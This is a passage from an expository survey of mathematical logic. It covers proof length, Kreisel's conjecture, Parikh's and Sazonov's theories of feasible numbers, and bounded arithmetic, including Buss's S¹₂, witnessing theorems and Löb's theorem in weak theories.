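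If we limit the number of lines in a proof instead of the number of symbols, a search through all the candidates might never end. Krajíček and Pudlák, in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs in First Order Logic*, trace the difficulty to function symbols. In a language without them, the number of lines gives a reasonable bound on the number of symbols, but with them a few lines may contain enormous terms, such as a 0 with a googolplex of S's in front of it.

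Parikh found a way around this in 1973 for a version of PA in which successor is the only function symbol. He showed that if a formula has a proof of at most k lines, it has one in which every formula contains at most ℓ logical connectives, where ℓ depends on k and on the complexity of the formula we want to prove. The terms may still be of any size, but a term in this language is a row of S's followed by 0 or a variable, so only its length can grow. Parikh could therefore translate the question of whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines into a question about adding whole numbers. The theory of addition alone, Presburger arithmetic, is decidable, so an algorithm can answer such questions.

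With richer terms, there may be no algorithm at all. Buss (1989), in *The Undecidability of k-Provability*, which appeared in a journal in 1991, studied the sequent calculus, a formulation of first-order logic due to Gerhard Gentzen. Each line of a proof there has the form A₁, …, Aₘ → B₁, …, Bₙ and means that if all the A's hold, then at least one of the B's does. Consider any set X of numbers that a program can list, such as the codes of all computer programs that eventually halt. Buss showed that there are a formula A(x) and a fixed number k such that, for every n,

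A(n) has a proof of at most k lines if and only if n is in X.

An algorithm that could tell which formulas have proofs of at most k lines could also tell which programs halt, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. So no computable function bounds the number of symbols these k-line proofs need, because with such a bound an algorithm could find out whether a formula has one by checking every proof with that many symbols or fewer.

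A proof consists of a skeleton, which records the rule used at each line, and the formulas that fill it in. For a fixed number of lines k, there are only finitely many skeletons. Filling one in means solving equations whose unknowns are terms, and such equations can express arithmetic. For example, one equation requires that replacing some of the a's in an unknown term β by Sa gives the same result as writing an S in front of β. The term SSa satisfies this, since both operations turn it into SSSa. The only solutions are a, Sa, SSa and so on, so β must represent a whole number. Buss found further equations that express addition and multiplication. Together these equations can encode any polynomial equation, and by Matiyasevich's theorem no algorithm decides which polynomial equations have solutions in whole numbers.

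Buss's theorem is about a particular system of pure logic, and he noted that the proof doesn't immediately carry over to all the usual ones. *k-Provability in PA* (Santos and Kahle, 2021) describes the question of whether provability in k steps is decidable as still open for the standard formulation of PA. The problem is known to be undecidable for PA if the skeleton is also specified, though Santos and Kahle identified some skeletons and some values of k for which an algorithm exists.

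### Kreisel's conjecture

Much of this work grew out of a question associated with the logician Georg Kreisel. If there is a fixed number c such that each of A(0), A(1), A(2), … has a proof in PA with at most c steps, does PA prove "for all x, A(x)"? The claim that it does is called Kreisel's conjecture, although Buss was not sure whether Kreisel had conjectured it or only posed it as a problem. The question makes sense only for steps, because the names of the numbers get longer and no fixed limit on symbols could cover all the instances.

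Cavagnetto (2005), in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, gives the intuition behind the conjecture. If n is very large and the proof of A(n) has few steps, the proof cannot use everything about the numeral for n, so it should also work for other numbers.

Hrubeš (2008) points out in *Kreisel's Conjecture with minimality principle* that this intuition is wrong in general. In PA with the usual induction axioms, a fixed number of steps is enough to prove that any given even number is even. The proof for 1,000,000 uses the equation 500,000 + 500,000 = 1,000,000, and PA can prove every true equation of this kind, with unary numerals, in a bounded number of steps. The same proof doesn't work for 1,000,001, so a proof with few steps can depend on a specific feature of a large number. This is not a counterexample to the conjecture, which requires proofs with few steps for every n.

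Whether the conjecture holds depends on how we formulate PA:

| Formulation of PA | Kreisel's conjecture |
|---|---|
| Successor is the only function symbol | true (Parikh) |
| Function symbols for successor and addition; a relation for multiplication | true |
| Function symbols for successor, addition and multiplication | open |
| The same, with a function symbol for subtraction added | false |
| A least-number principle replaces induction, with finitely many axioms for identity | true (Hrubeš) |

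The least-number principle is that if some number has a property, there is a smallest number that has it. Hrubeš's result holds for any finite set of added function symbols. Parikh used the theorem in the first row for his speedup result.

The third row is the standard formulation. Matthias Baaz announced a proof of the conjecture in the late 1980s, but Buss reported that the details had not been fully worked out, and MathWorld credits Baaz with a special case. Santos and Kahle still called the conjecture open in 2021. Hrubeš thought the conjecture was less attractive as a mathematical problem because it is sensitive to the choice of axioms, but that our failure to settle it shows how little we understand the role of function symbols in proofs.

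A limit on the number of steps in a proof is a poor model of a reasoner's limited resources. A proof within the limit may still be too long to write down, and in some systems no program can determine whether a proof within the limit exists. Work on programs that search for proofs therefore counts symbols instead. But a limit on symbols restricts only the length of the proof, not the time spent looking for it.

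## From 1971: feasible numbers and contradictions too long to reach

An inconsistent theory is worthless if proofs can be any length. But a reasoner who can only use proofs up to a certain length may still be able to rely on it, as long as its shortest proof of a contradiction is longer than that limit. Parikh constructed theories of this kind in 1971 to make precise an idea put forward by some critics of the infinite, that certain finite numbers are too large for anyone to reach.

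### Numbers that nobody can write down

Ordinary arithmetic treats 10 and 67^(257^729) as objects of the same kind, although the second has about 10¹⁷⁵⁷ decimal digits and nobody could write it out. The logician Paul Bernays considered this a strong idealisation that intuitionists also make. They accept that something exists only if one can construct it, yet they claim that this number has a decimal numeral. Parikh's *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* opens with Bernays's question of what that claim could mean. Buss quotes Parikh on the "large element of phantasy in conventional mathematics", which Parikh thought one could sensibly reject.

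Alexander Esenin-Volpin had already tried to rebuild mathematics without such numbers. Sazonov (1995), in *On Feasible Numbers*, recalls that Esenin-Volpin asked in 1959 how far the "and so on" goes in "0, 1, 2, 3, and so on". He answered that it goes up to exhaustion. According to Carbone (1999), in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*, Esenin-Volpin proposed a set of feasible numbers that contains the successor of each of its members, even though every member is below a fixed number such as 10¹².

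This sounds like the paradox of the heap. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, we end up with a heap of no grains. Michael Dummett examined a numerical version in "Wang's Paradox": 0 is small; if n is small, so is n + 1; therefore every number is small. He used it to attack strict finitism, the view that the only numbers that exist are those we can represent in practice. In one of his examples, a number n is apodictic if someone could actually produce a proof with at least n steps. It seems we can always add one more step to a proof, yet nobody could produce one with 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Dummett argued that strict finitists are committed to sets of numbers that are closed under adding one and still have an upper bound, and that this is inconsistent even by their own standards. Magidor disputed both claims in *Strict Finitism Refuted?* (2007), though *On the Coherence of Strict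 Finitism* (2019) concludes that some of her counterarguments fail.

Parikh accepted the inconsistency and asked how long it takes to derive it.

### Parikh's almost consistent theory

Parikh added to PA a new predicate F(x), meaning "x is feasible", with these axioms:

- F(0).
- If F(x), then F(x + 1).
- If F(x) and F(y), then F(x + y) and F(x · y).
- If F(x) and y < x, then F(y).
- Not F(θ), where θ is a fixed expression for one enormous number.

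He did not allow F in the induction axioms. With induction, the first two axioms would give "for all x, F(x)" and contradict the last one within a few lines.

This theory, PA_F, is inconsistent anyway. We can start from F(0) and apply the second axiom θ times to reach F(θ). But that proof has at least θ steps, and Parikh showed that every other contradiction is also very long if θ is large enough. He called such theories almost consistent. If T is PA_F, then Con_T(n) is true up to some very large n and false from there on.

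His theorem also covers sentences other than contradictions. In Carbone's formulation:

Let Π be a proof in PA_F of a sentence B that does not contain F. There is a primitive recursive function f such that, if θ > f(Π), then PA proves B.

A short enough proof in this inconsistent theory is therefore as trustworthy as a proof in PA, provided that its conclusion doesn't contain the feasibility predicate F. The theorem does not guarantee that B has a short proof in PA. Let m = 2¹⁰²⁴. Squaring 2 ten times gives m, so F(m) has a short proof. If θ were at most m, then F(θ) would follow, contradicting the last axiom, so m < θ. This inequality is true and contains no F, and we proved it without looking at how θ is built up. Carbone suggests that such shortcuts might give PA_F a speedup over PA.

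The function f grows extremely fast. Write e(i, x) for a tower of i 2s with x at the top. As Carbone reports Parikh's bound, θ must exceed

e(e(k(k + 1)/2, r) · n, 1).

Here k is the number of times the proof uses an axiom of the form A(t) → "there is an x such that A(x)" where A contains F. The number of quantifiers in those A's is r, and n is the number of certain uses of the axioms for F. If r = 1 and n = 3, then k = 1 gives a tower of six 2s, and k = 2 gives a tower of forty-eight 2s. With k = 3, the height of the tower is three times the value of a tower of six 2s. The parts of the proof that do not involve F can be any length.

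### Reaching large numbers by layers

To see why θ has to be so large, we can forget about the axioms for addition and multiplication and use only F(0) and "if F(x), then F(x + 1)". The obvious proof of F(1024) uses the second axiom 1,024 times. A shorter one starts with a definition:

G(x) means: for all y, F(y) → F(y + x).

In other words, G holds of the numbers that we can add to any feasible number without leaving the feasible numbers. Three facts about G have short proofs:

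1. G(1), because F is closed under adding one.
2. If G(a) and G(b), then G(a + b). Given F(y), we get F(y + a) from G(a), and then F(y + a + b) from G(b).
3. If G(x), then F(x). Take y = 0.

Since G is closed under addition, doubling takes us from G(1) to G(2), G(4), and so on, reaching G(1024) after ten steps. The third fact then gives F(1024).

We can use the same trick on G. Let H(x) mean that for all y, G(y) → G(y · 2ˣ). Then H(1) holds because G is closed under doubling. H is also closed under addition, since multiplying by 2ᵃ and then by 2ᵇ multiplies by 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ. Ten doublings give H(1024), and with y = 1 this gives G(2¹⁰²⁴). PA can prove the facts about exponents used here because they don't mention F, so ordinary induction applies to them.

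| Predicate | Definition | What ten doublings prove |
|---|---|---|
| G(x) | for all y, F(y) → F(y + x) | F(1024) |
| H(x) | for all y, G(y) → G(y · 2ˣ) | F(2¹⁰²⁴) |
| K(x) | for all y, H(y) → H(y · 2ˣ) | F(2^(2¹⁰²⁴)) |

Each further layer adds an exponential. Logicians call formulas such as G, H and K definable cuts because they appear to cut off an initial stretch of the numbers that has no last member. The name is unrelated to the cut rule.

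So Esenin-Volpin's bound of 10¹² would be too small for Parikh's theory. Since 2⁴⁰ is greater than 10¹², forty doublings with G are enough for a contradiction. If θ is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, H gives an equally short contradiction. A tower of a thousand 2s is also too small, because about a thousand layers reach it.

Each definition mentions the previous predicate twice, so the thousandth predicate, written out in full, would contain more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. Sazonov objects to a similar proof on these grounds, arguing that without abbreviations it establishes only that some imaginary proof exists. However, Pudlák describes a method due to Jeanne Ferrante and Charles Rackoff for rewriting such definitions so that the earlier predicate occurs only once. The formulas then grow only polynomially with the number of layers.

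Sazonov gives Parikh's excluded number, θ, as a tower of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ 2s. *unsurveyability* (Silver, 1998), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, quotes a remark by Sazonov that puts the shortest contradiction in theories of this kind at more than about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. This bound fits the layered proofs, which would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ layers to reach θ. It doesn't follow from the formula Carbone reports, which already exceeds θ when k = 3.

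### The price of doing without lemmas

The layered proofs are short because they prove general lemmas, such as "if G(a) and G(b), then G(a + b)", and reuse them. The cut rule permits this. Suppose we forbid it and again use only the axioms F(0) and "if F(x), then F(x + 1)". A proof of F(1024) must then apply the second axiom to every number from 0 to 1,023. If it left out 500, for example, we could reinterpret F(x) as "x is at most 500". Everything the proof assumed would be true, but F(1024) would be false. So without lemmas, the ten doublings expand into 1,024 steps, and the short proof of F(2¹⁰²⁴) expands into 2¹⁰²⁴ steps.

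A similar reinterpretation explains why Parikh's theorem holds. We start with a proof in PA_F of a sentence B that doesn't contain F, and remove every lemma that does. In the simplest case, the resulting proof applies "if F(x), then F(x + 1)" only to particular numbers. If it does so fewer than θ times, it misses some number j below θ. If we then read F(x) as "x is at most j", PA can prove all the axioms for F that the proof uses, including "not F(θ)". This reading doesn't change B, which doesn't contain F, so we have a proof of B in PA. Closure under addition and multiplication lets a proof reach larger numbers in fewer steps, so θ must be larger. Parikh's proof used an older technique of David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann, and Albert Dragalin later gave one that removes lemmas.

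Gerhard Gentzen had proved in the 1930s that lemmas are always dispensable in pure logic, but Pudlák notes that removing them can make a proof much longer. No fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the increase. The layers are an example, since each additional layer adds another exponential to the number of steps in the proof without lemmas. Carbone used a similar construction by Robert Solovay to show that one cannot essentially improve Parikh's bound. Dragalin's bound also counts the steps that do not involve F, and Carbone left open whether it is the best possible.

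In another example from Carbone, a proof of F(65,536) takes 27 lines and uses the axiom for multiplication only once. It first shows that F(x) implies F(x²) for every x. Applying this lemma twice shows that F(x) implies F(x⁴), and applying the new lemma twice shows that it implies F(x¹⁶). Setting x = 2 gives F(65,536). Ten more lines square the exponent again and reach 2²⁵⁶. So counting how often a proof uses the axioms for F doesn't show how large a number it can reach.

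Carbone also shows the reuse in a graph that traces each occurrence of F through a proof, from the formulas where it enters to those that depend on it. The paths in this graph never return to their starting point in a proof without the cut rule, but they do in the short proofs of F(m) for very large m, because those proofs feed the conclusion of a lemma back into the same lemma. Carbone proved that, for some constant c > 0, every proof of F(m) with at most c · log log m lines contains such a cycle.

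### Sazonov's theory of feasible numbers

Sazonov regarded Parikh's theory as only a first approximation. Intuitively, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is already infeasible, since it exceeds the number of electrons in the universe, but an axiom excluding it from F leads to a short contradiction. He decided to change the logic instead of raising the bound.

His theory, FEAS, has symbols for 0, 1, addition, "less than" and the whole-number part of the logarithm to base 2. It has no predicate F, because all its variables stand for feasible numbers. Besides some ordinary axioms, it has this one:

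for all y, log₂ log₂ y < 10.

This means every number is below 2¹⁰²⁴. Sazonov then restricts what counts as a proof. Every term must be short enough to write down, and the proof must be normal, meaning roughly that it never introduces a logical connective only to eliminate it again. Normal proofs correspond to proofs without the cut rule.

With these restrictions, a normal proof of a contradiction would be too long to write out. It would have to contain a term whose value is at least 2¹⁰²⁴. In this language a term's value never exceeds its number of symbols, so the term would need at least 2¹⁰²⁴ symbols.

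FEAS has other strange properties. A number x is a middle number if 2ˣ exists. FEAS proves that 0 is a middle number, that 1,024 is not, and that if x is a middle number, so is x + 1. In ordinary logic, 1,024 applications of modus ponens would derive a contradiction from these results. But each application would use an implication the proof had just introduced, so the proof would not be normal. Sazonov says that nobody will ever find a permitted proof that even 50 is a middle number, since it would have to name 2⁵⁰ using only 0, 1 and addition.

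FEAS also proves that the middle numbers are *not* closed under adding one, so it proves both a sentence and its negation. Sazonov replies that we should call a theory contradictory only if it proves everything, which FEAS does not do with permitted proofs. In ordinary logic, a theory that proves a sentence and its negation can prove everything by modus ponens, but FEAS doesn't always allow modus ponens.

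This is a serious drawback, and Sazonov admitted that the restriction to normal proofs seemed too strong. He outlined a more liberal system that doesn't restrict the rules for "and", "or" and "if", and only prevents a proof from introducing a quantifier and later eliminating it. He regarded that combination as a hidden way of abbreviating long terms.

### Is the boundary arbitrary?

An obvious objection is that nothing distinguishes 2¹⁰²⁴ from its neighbours. Silver asked whether any of these theories was natural rather than ad hoc. Sazonov answers that 2¹⁰²⁴ is infeasible whatever computers people build. He considered replacing the 10 in his axiom with 6 or 5, which would exclude 2⁶⁴ or 2³², but thought those versions might depend on the technology of the day. His answer is a good reason to believe the axiom, although many other numbers would have served just as well.

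He also had a reason to prefer a fixed bound to one that grows with the size of the problem. Suppose each player in chess makes two moves per turn and the game ends after at most 100 moves. White can avoid losing, because if Black had a winning strategy, White could begin by moving a knight out and back, and Black would then face the position White started from. But this argument doesn't show White how to play. Complexity theory can describe how hard the game becomes on an n × n board as n increases, but people play on an 8 × 8 board. A reasoner with a budget of a million symbols also has a fixed bound.

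The dependence on notation is more serious. If we add a symbol for doubling to FEAS, with the axiom that doubling x gives x + x, the theory has a normal contradiction whose terms have only about 1,000 symbols. This is because a thousand doubling symbols in front of a 1 now name a number that used to need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. Sazonov accepts this dependence. He sees abbreviations as mathematical tools that affect which numbers exist, so he thinks we should choose them as carefully as axioms and then stick to them.

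That works for a program that searches for proofs in one fixed system. It is less convincing for mathematicians, who introduce notation whenever they need it, and it fails for Critch's proof systems, which allow abbreviations. There, c₁ could stand for 1 + 1, c₂ for c₁ + c₁ and so on, and about a thousand such abbreviations would lead to a contradiction in FEAS. Parikh's theory is more robust because it allows lemmas and function symbols that FEAS forbids, but it has to exclude a far larger number.

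Strict finitists have a further problem because, as Sazonov says, the proof that contradictions in Parikh's theory are long belongs to ordinary mathematics, roughly ZF set theory. The proof can reassure someone who already accepts large finite numbers, but a finitist who doubts that a tower of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ 2s exists has no obvious reason to trust it.

Sazonov also noted that Gödel's argument for the unprovability of consistency does not work for theories like FEAS, and he left open what happens instead. The obstacle is the distribution condition, which depends on modus ponens. If a reasoner may not use lemmas, the shortest proof of χ can be longer than those of φ → χ and φ by more than any fixed number of exponentials. The proofs of φ → χ and φ may therefore fit the reasoner's budget while every proof of χ far exceeds it. Parikh's 1971 paper also contains a consistent theory that keeps modus ponens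 and restricts induction instead.

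## 1971 to 1993: arithmetic restricted to feasible reasoning

The consistent theory in Parikh's 1971 paper is PA without most of its induction axioms, and it cannot prove that 2ˣ exists for every x. Stephen Cook and Samuel Buss later designed theories whose theorems correspond closely to polynomial-time algorithms. These theories describe a reasoner who uses only feasible concepts, but they do not limit proof length. Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem hold in Buss's theories.

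### Induction for bounded formulas

A bounded quantifier has the form "for all y ≤ t" or "there is a y ≤ t", where t is a term such as x·x + 3. In a bounded formula every quantifier is bounded, so a finite search can determine whether the formula holds of given numbers. For example, a bounded formula can express "x is prime" because no divisor of x is larger than x. Parikh kept the induction axioms only for bounded formulas. Logicians now call his theory IΔ₀ and theories of this kind bounded arithmetic.

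PA proves that 2ˣ always exists by induction on the formula "there is a y such that y = 2ˣ". The number 2⁰ exists, and doubling 2ˣ gives 2ˣ⁺¹. A bounded formula can express y = 2ˣ, but "there is a y" has no bound here. Every term in the language is a polynomial, and 2ˣ outgrows all polynomials. IΔ₀ therefore lacks this induction axiom, and by Parikh's theorem no other proof will work either:

If IΔ₀ proves "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)", where A is bounded, then for some polynomial p it proves "for every x there is a y ≤ p(x) such that A(x, y)".

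A function is provably total in a theory if the theory proves that the function has a value for every input. By Parikh's theorem, the provably total functions of IΔ₀ grow no faster than polynomials.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose no polynomial is large enough. The compactness theorem, a standard result of logic, then gives a structure that satisfies IΔ₀ and contains an infinitely large element a such that A(a, y) fails whenever y is below one of the powers a, a², a³ and so on. Discarding every element larger than all these powers leaves a set closed under addition and multiplication. When a bounded formula is applied to elements of this set, its quantifiers range only over the set, so the induction axioms of IΔ₀ still hold. But no y in the set satisfies A(a, y), so IΔ₀ does not prove that every x has a y satisfying A(x, y).

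### The smash function

Polynomial growth is too slow for reasoning about algorithms. If |x| is the number of binary digits of x, then x·x has about 2|x| digits, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm may produce an output with |x|² digits. Even simple operations on formulas can produce outputs of this length. Buss gives the example of substitution in *Bounded Arithmetic I*. Replacing each variable in a formula of m symbols with a term of m symbols can produce a formula of close to m² symbols.

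Edward Nelson introduced a function with the right growth, called smash:

x # y = 2^(|x|·|y|).

Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris obtained much the same growth by adding the axiom Ω₁ to IΔ₀. The table gives the lengths of some numbers when x is 1,000,000.

| Number | Binary digits |
|---|---|
| x | 20 |
| x · x | 40 |
| x # x | 401 |
| (x # x) # x | 8,021 |
| 2ˣ | 1,000,001 |

Smash multiplies lengths, so nesting it gives numbers with about |x|³ digits, |x|⁴ digits, and so on. The output of a polynomial-time algorithm fits within such a length, and so does a complete record of its run. Nesting smash still can't produce 2ˣ, because the length of 2ˣ is exponential in |x|.

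### Cook's PV and Buss's S¹₂

Cook's theory PV, from 1975, has a function symbol for every polynomial-time algorithm. It relies on Alan Cobham's description of the polynomial-time functions, which doesn't refer to machines. As Oliveira (2025) explains in *Meta-Mathematics of Computational Complexity Theory*, the description starts with a few simple functions, including smash, and forms new ones by composition and a restricted kind of recursion. In this recursion, f(y) may depend on f(⌊y/2⌋) but must never exceed the value of a function already defined.

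For y = 1,000,000 this recursion takes only 20 steps. The limit on f(y) is still necessary, because starting from 2 and squaring 20 times gives 2^(2²⁰), which has more than a million binary digits.

PV consists of equations. A later extension, PV₁, has ordinary first-order logic and allows induction for properties that a polynomial-time algorithm can check.

Buss (1986), in *Bounded Arithmetic*, studied a family of stronger theories, of which S¹₂ is the most important here. It allows induction for NP properties, which have the form "there is a y ≤ t such that R(x, y)", where a polynomial-time algorithm can check R. However, the induction proceeds by halving:

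If φ(0) holds, and φ(⌊x/2⌋) implies φ(x) for every x, then φ(x) holds for every x.

Ordinary induction takes a million steps to get from 0 to 1,000,000, while this form takes 20. In general it takes |x| steps to reach x. It is equivalent to ordinary induction up to |x| instead of up to x.

### Turning proofs into algorithms

Restricting induction in this way limits what S¹₂ can prove to exist. Buss's witnessing theorem is:

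If S¹₂ proves "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where R is a property that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, then some polynomial-time algorithm finds such a y for every x.

The proof converts a formal proof into a program. One first removes lemmas more complicated than NP properties. Each remaining step then becomes a short procedure that computes the numbers whose existence the step asserts. An induction becomes a loop that repeats the procedure for the induction step, which turns a witness for φ(⌊x/2⌋) into a witness for φ(x). The loop runs |x| times, and the bound t keeps the witnesses short, so the program takes polynomial time. With ordinary induction, the loop could run x times, which is exponential in |x|.

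Conversely, Buss states in *Bounded Arithmetic and Witnessing* that S¹₂ can define every polynomial-time function and prove that it is total.

### What a proof about factors would imply

Consider the sentence "every composite number has a proper factor", meaning a divisor other than 1 and the number itself. If "composite" means having a proper factor, the sentence is trivial and we learn nothing from its proof. But we could also define a composite number as one that fails the primality test of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, known as AKS. The sentence then becomes:

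For every x > 1, either x passes the AKS test or some y is a proper factor of x.

If S¹₂ proved this, some polynomial-time algorithm would produce a proper factor of any number that fails the test. Given 91, for example, it would return 7 or 13. We could then factor any number completely by running the algorithm again on the factors. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this on an ordinary computer, and much of modern cryptography depends on there being none.

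Jalali and Ježil (2025) make this point about PV₁ in *Feasibility of Primality in Bounded Arithmetic*, and they consider a fast factoring algorithm extremely unlikely. They prove the correctness of AKS in a stronger theory that can count the elements of certain sets. The sentence is therefore true and has a proof of ordinary length, but it probably has no proof of any length in S¹₂.

S¹₂ proves that every number above 1 has a prime divisor. Any x above 1 can be written as a product of k numbers greater than 1, with k as large as possible. For 60, this gives 2 · 2 · 3 · 5, with k = 4. Every factor must be prime, since splitting a composite factor would give a larger k. S¹₂ can prove that a largest k exists because k is at most |x|.

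This proof doesn't yield a factoring algorithm. The witnessing theorem requires a property that S¹₂ can check, and "y is prime" doesn't qualify because it means that no number is a proper factor of y. We could replace it with "y passes the AKS test" only if S¹₂ proved that every prime passes, and such a proof would itself make factoring easy.

### Why PV₁ probably cannot prove that prime divisors exist

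PV₁ lacks the principle that supplies the largest k. *Prime Factorization in Models of PV1* (Ježil, 2025) showed that PV₁ probably cannot prove the result another way.

A Boolean circuit is a network of *and*, *or* and *not* gates built for inputs of one fixed length. He assumes that no family of polynomial-size circuits can, for every n, factor a constant fraction of the products of two n-bit primes. Cryptographers commonly make assumptions of this kind.

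The proof uses a theorem of Krajíček, Pudlák and Gaisi Takeuti from 1991. If PV₁ proves that every number has a prime divisor, then by this theorem there is a fixed number c and a polynomial-time "student" who can find a prime divisor of x in at most c attempts, with help from a "teacher". The student proposes a divisor of x, and if it isn't prime, the teacher replies with a proper factor of it. The student must succeed whatever correct replies the teacher gives.

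Suppose c = 3, and let x be the product of eight distinct primes. The teacher tries to help as little as possible:

1. The student proposes x. The teacher replies with the product of four of the primes.
2. The student proposes that number, or x divided by it. The teacher replies with the product of two of its four primes.
3. The student makes a final proposal. By dividing and taking common factors of the numbers seen so far, the student can obtain only products of two or more primes.

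To succeed, the student must therefore separate two primes that the teacher has not separated. We can use this to factor an unknown product N = pq. We choose six other primes at random, multiply N by all six, and run the student on the result while playing the teacher ourselves. We don't know p or q, but we can treat them as a single block until the teacher would have to separate them.

We repeat this for every order of the eight primes, so that the student cannot tell p and q from the other six. There are 28 pairs of primes, so if all eight are distinct, the student separates p from q in at least 1/28 of the orders. In those cases, the greatest common divisor of N and the student's proposal is p or q. This contradicts the assumption that factoring is hard.

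The argument works for any c if we start with 2ᶜ primes. Under Ježil's assumption there is a structure that satisfies PV₁ and contains a number m with no prime divisor. Every divisor of m above 1 has a smaller divisor above 1, and so on without end. Ordinary induction would rule this out, but PV₁ doesn't have enough induction to do so.

### Which complexity bounds feasible theories can prove

Researchers also ask whether these theories can settle questions about computation, such as P versus NP. Weak theories can prove a surprising amount. Oliveira reports that PV₁ proves the PCP theorem, a deep result by which one can rewrite proofs so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits. An extension called APC₁, which corresponds to polynomial-time algorithms that use randomness, proves several lower bounds on circuit size, for example that circuits of limited depth need very many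 gates to tell whether the input has an odd number of 1s.

But *Unprovability of Strong Complexity Lower Bounds in Bounded Arithmetic* (2023) showed that *some* stronger lower bounds can't be proved. There are also upper bounds that PV₁ can't prove. *Parallelism and Adaptivity in Student-Teacher Witnessing* (2026) shows this, without unproven assumptions, even when PV₁ is extended with an axiom scheme that collects polynomially many witnesses into a single sequence. For every exponent k, there is a polynomial-time algorithm h such that, for every constant c, the extended theory does not prove that circuits of size c·nᵏ can compute h on inputs of length n.

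The theorem shows only that the theory is consistent with h needing larger circuits, so h may not actually need them. Oliveira remarks that such a consistency result can be at least as important as the unprovability result it restates.

Provability in these theories is closely related to proof length in propositional logic. A Frege system is a textbook system for propositional logic, and extended Frege also allows a proof to abbreviate long formulas. Suppose PV₁ or S¹₂ proves that every number x has a certain polynomial-time property. For each length n, we can translate "every x with n digits has the property" into a propositional formula. *Quantified propositional calculi and narrow implicit proofs* (2026) calls the arithmetical proof a very succinct description of extended Frege proofs of all these formulas, whose length is polynomial in n. If we could show that the formulas have no polynomial-length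 extended Frege proofs, then S¹₂ could not prove the original statement.

This method would be powerful if we had good lower bounds on extended Frege proofs, but researchers have proved strong bounds only for much weaker systems. According to *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026), Alexander Razborov showed that certain restricted systems have no efficient proofs of any superpolynomial lower bound on circuit size. In 2015 he conjectured the same for Frege systems.

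### A limit on induction is not a limit on length

A reasoner who uses PA with a budget of a million symbols differs greatly from one who uses S¹₂ with no budget. Each can prove things the other can't:

| Sentence | PA with a budget of a million symbols | S¹₂ with no budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2ˣ exists for every x | provable | not provable |
| 2^(2¹⁰⁰⁰) exists | provable | provable, also with a short proof |
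| The googolplex sentence γ | not provable | provable, but only with enormous proofs |

The short proof in the second row reaches large numbers in stages. Let I(x) mean that 2ˣ exists. S¹₂ proves that if I(a) and I(b), then I(a + b), because 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ is the product of 2ᵃ and 2ᵇ. Starting from I(1), a thousand doublings give I(2¹⁰⁰⁰). S¹₂ can therefore prove that particular extremely large numbers exist, although it can't prove that exponentiation is total.

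In the third row, S¹₂ proves γ by the same exhaustive check as PA, since nothing limits the length of its proofs.

### Löb's theorem in S¹₂

In S¹₂, □φ still means that φ has a proof of some length. Berarducci and Verbrugge (1993), in *On the provability logic of bounded arithmetic*, note that every reasonable theory at least as strong as S¹₂ satisfies the derivability conditions if we use efficient codes and binary numerals. The thirteen-line derivation of Löb's theorem then works as it does in PA, and Gödel's second theorem follows.

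Inner necessitation, □φ → □□φ, relies on both smash and binary numerals. If φ has a proof of n symbols, we can prove □φ by writing out that proof's code in binary and checking it, which takes a number of symbols polynomial in n. S¹₂ must prove that this longer proof exists, and smash provides numbers large enough to code it. In unary notation the code alone would take about 2ⁿ symbols, and S¹₂ cannot prove that strings of that length always exist.

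So Löb's theorem holds even for a reasoner limited to feasible arithmetic, who can prove only polynomial-time functions total, as long as □ covers proofs of every length.

If we restrict □ to short proofs, more becomes provable. By Löb's theorem, a theory does not prove "if φ has a proof, then φ" unless it proves φ. But Verbrugge showed that, for every number k, IΔ₀ with the axiom Ω₁ proves

if φ has a proof with code at most k, then φ.

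Verbrugge called this the small reflection principle. The theory also proves that it can do this for every k. She showed this using an efficient definition of truth for short formulas. Checking all the codes up to k would not have been enough, because the proof would be exponentially long in |k|, and the theory can't prove that such long proofs always exist. By the counterpart of Parikh's theorem for this theory, the proofs for each k have length polynomial in |k|. When length is counted in symbols, the theory therefore proves □ₙφ → φ with a proof of length polynomial in n, even when φ is false.

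### Is the logic of provability the same?

The derivability conditions and Löb's theorem are general laws about □. Adding them to propositional logic gives a system called GL. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL contains all the laws of this kind that hold for provability in PA. Provability in a feasible theory might obey additional laws.

Berarducci and Verbrugge studied this question for IΔ₀ with the axiom Ω₁, a theory with the growth rate of S¹₂ and induction for all bounded formulas. Every law of GL holds for this theory, but they could not determine whether any other laws do. Solovay's proof for PA uses a general form of inner necessitation: PA proves that if a search for a number with some checkable property succeeds, then its success is provable.

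A feasible theory probably does not satisfy this general form. Suppose it proved the following for every propositional formula x:

If x is a tautology, then "x is a tautology" has a proof.

The counterpart of Parikh's theorem would bound the length of the proof by a polynomial in the length of x. Every tautology would then have a short, quickly checkable certificate. This would imply NP = coNP, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable evidence. Most complexity theorists do not believe this equality. The difficulty does not arise for theories that prove exponentiation total, and GL is again the complete logic for them.

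The partial results concern finite trees. Each node represents a possible situation, and □A holds at a node if A holds at every node above it. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when it holds at the root of every such tree. Solovay assigned an arithmetical sentence to each node so that provability among the sentences reflects the structure of the tree. This turned each counterexample in a tree into a counterexample in PA.

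Berarducci and Verbrugge did this in the feasible theory for all trees that do not contain a certain six-node tree. That tree has a root, one node above it, and two branches of two nodes each above that node. Any additional law could therefore fail only on trees that contain this pattern.

They also gave a reason to doubt that such a law exists. If some class of finite trees determines the logic of the feasible theory, then every binary tree embeds in a member of that class. They thought it unlikely that a class of trees determines the logic unless the logic is GL, but this doesn't rule out a logic that no class of trees determines. Löb's theorem holds either way, because all the laws of GL hold in the theory.

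### Nelson's predicative arithmetic

Nelson worked with weak theories because he thought unrestricted induction was circular. A formula used in induction may refer to all the numbers, but induction is supposed to define the numbers. In his predicative arithmetic, he started from Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction axioms, and accepted only what he could justify from there.

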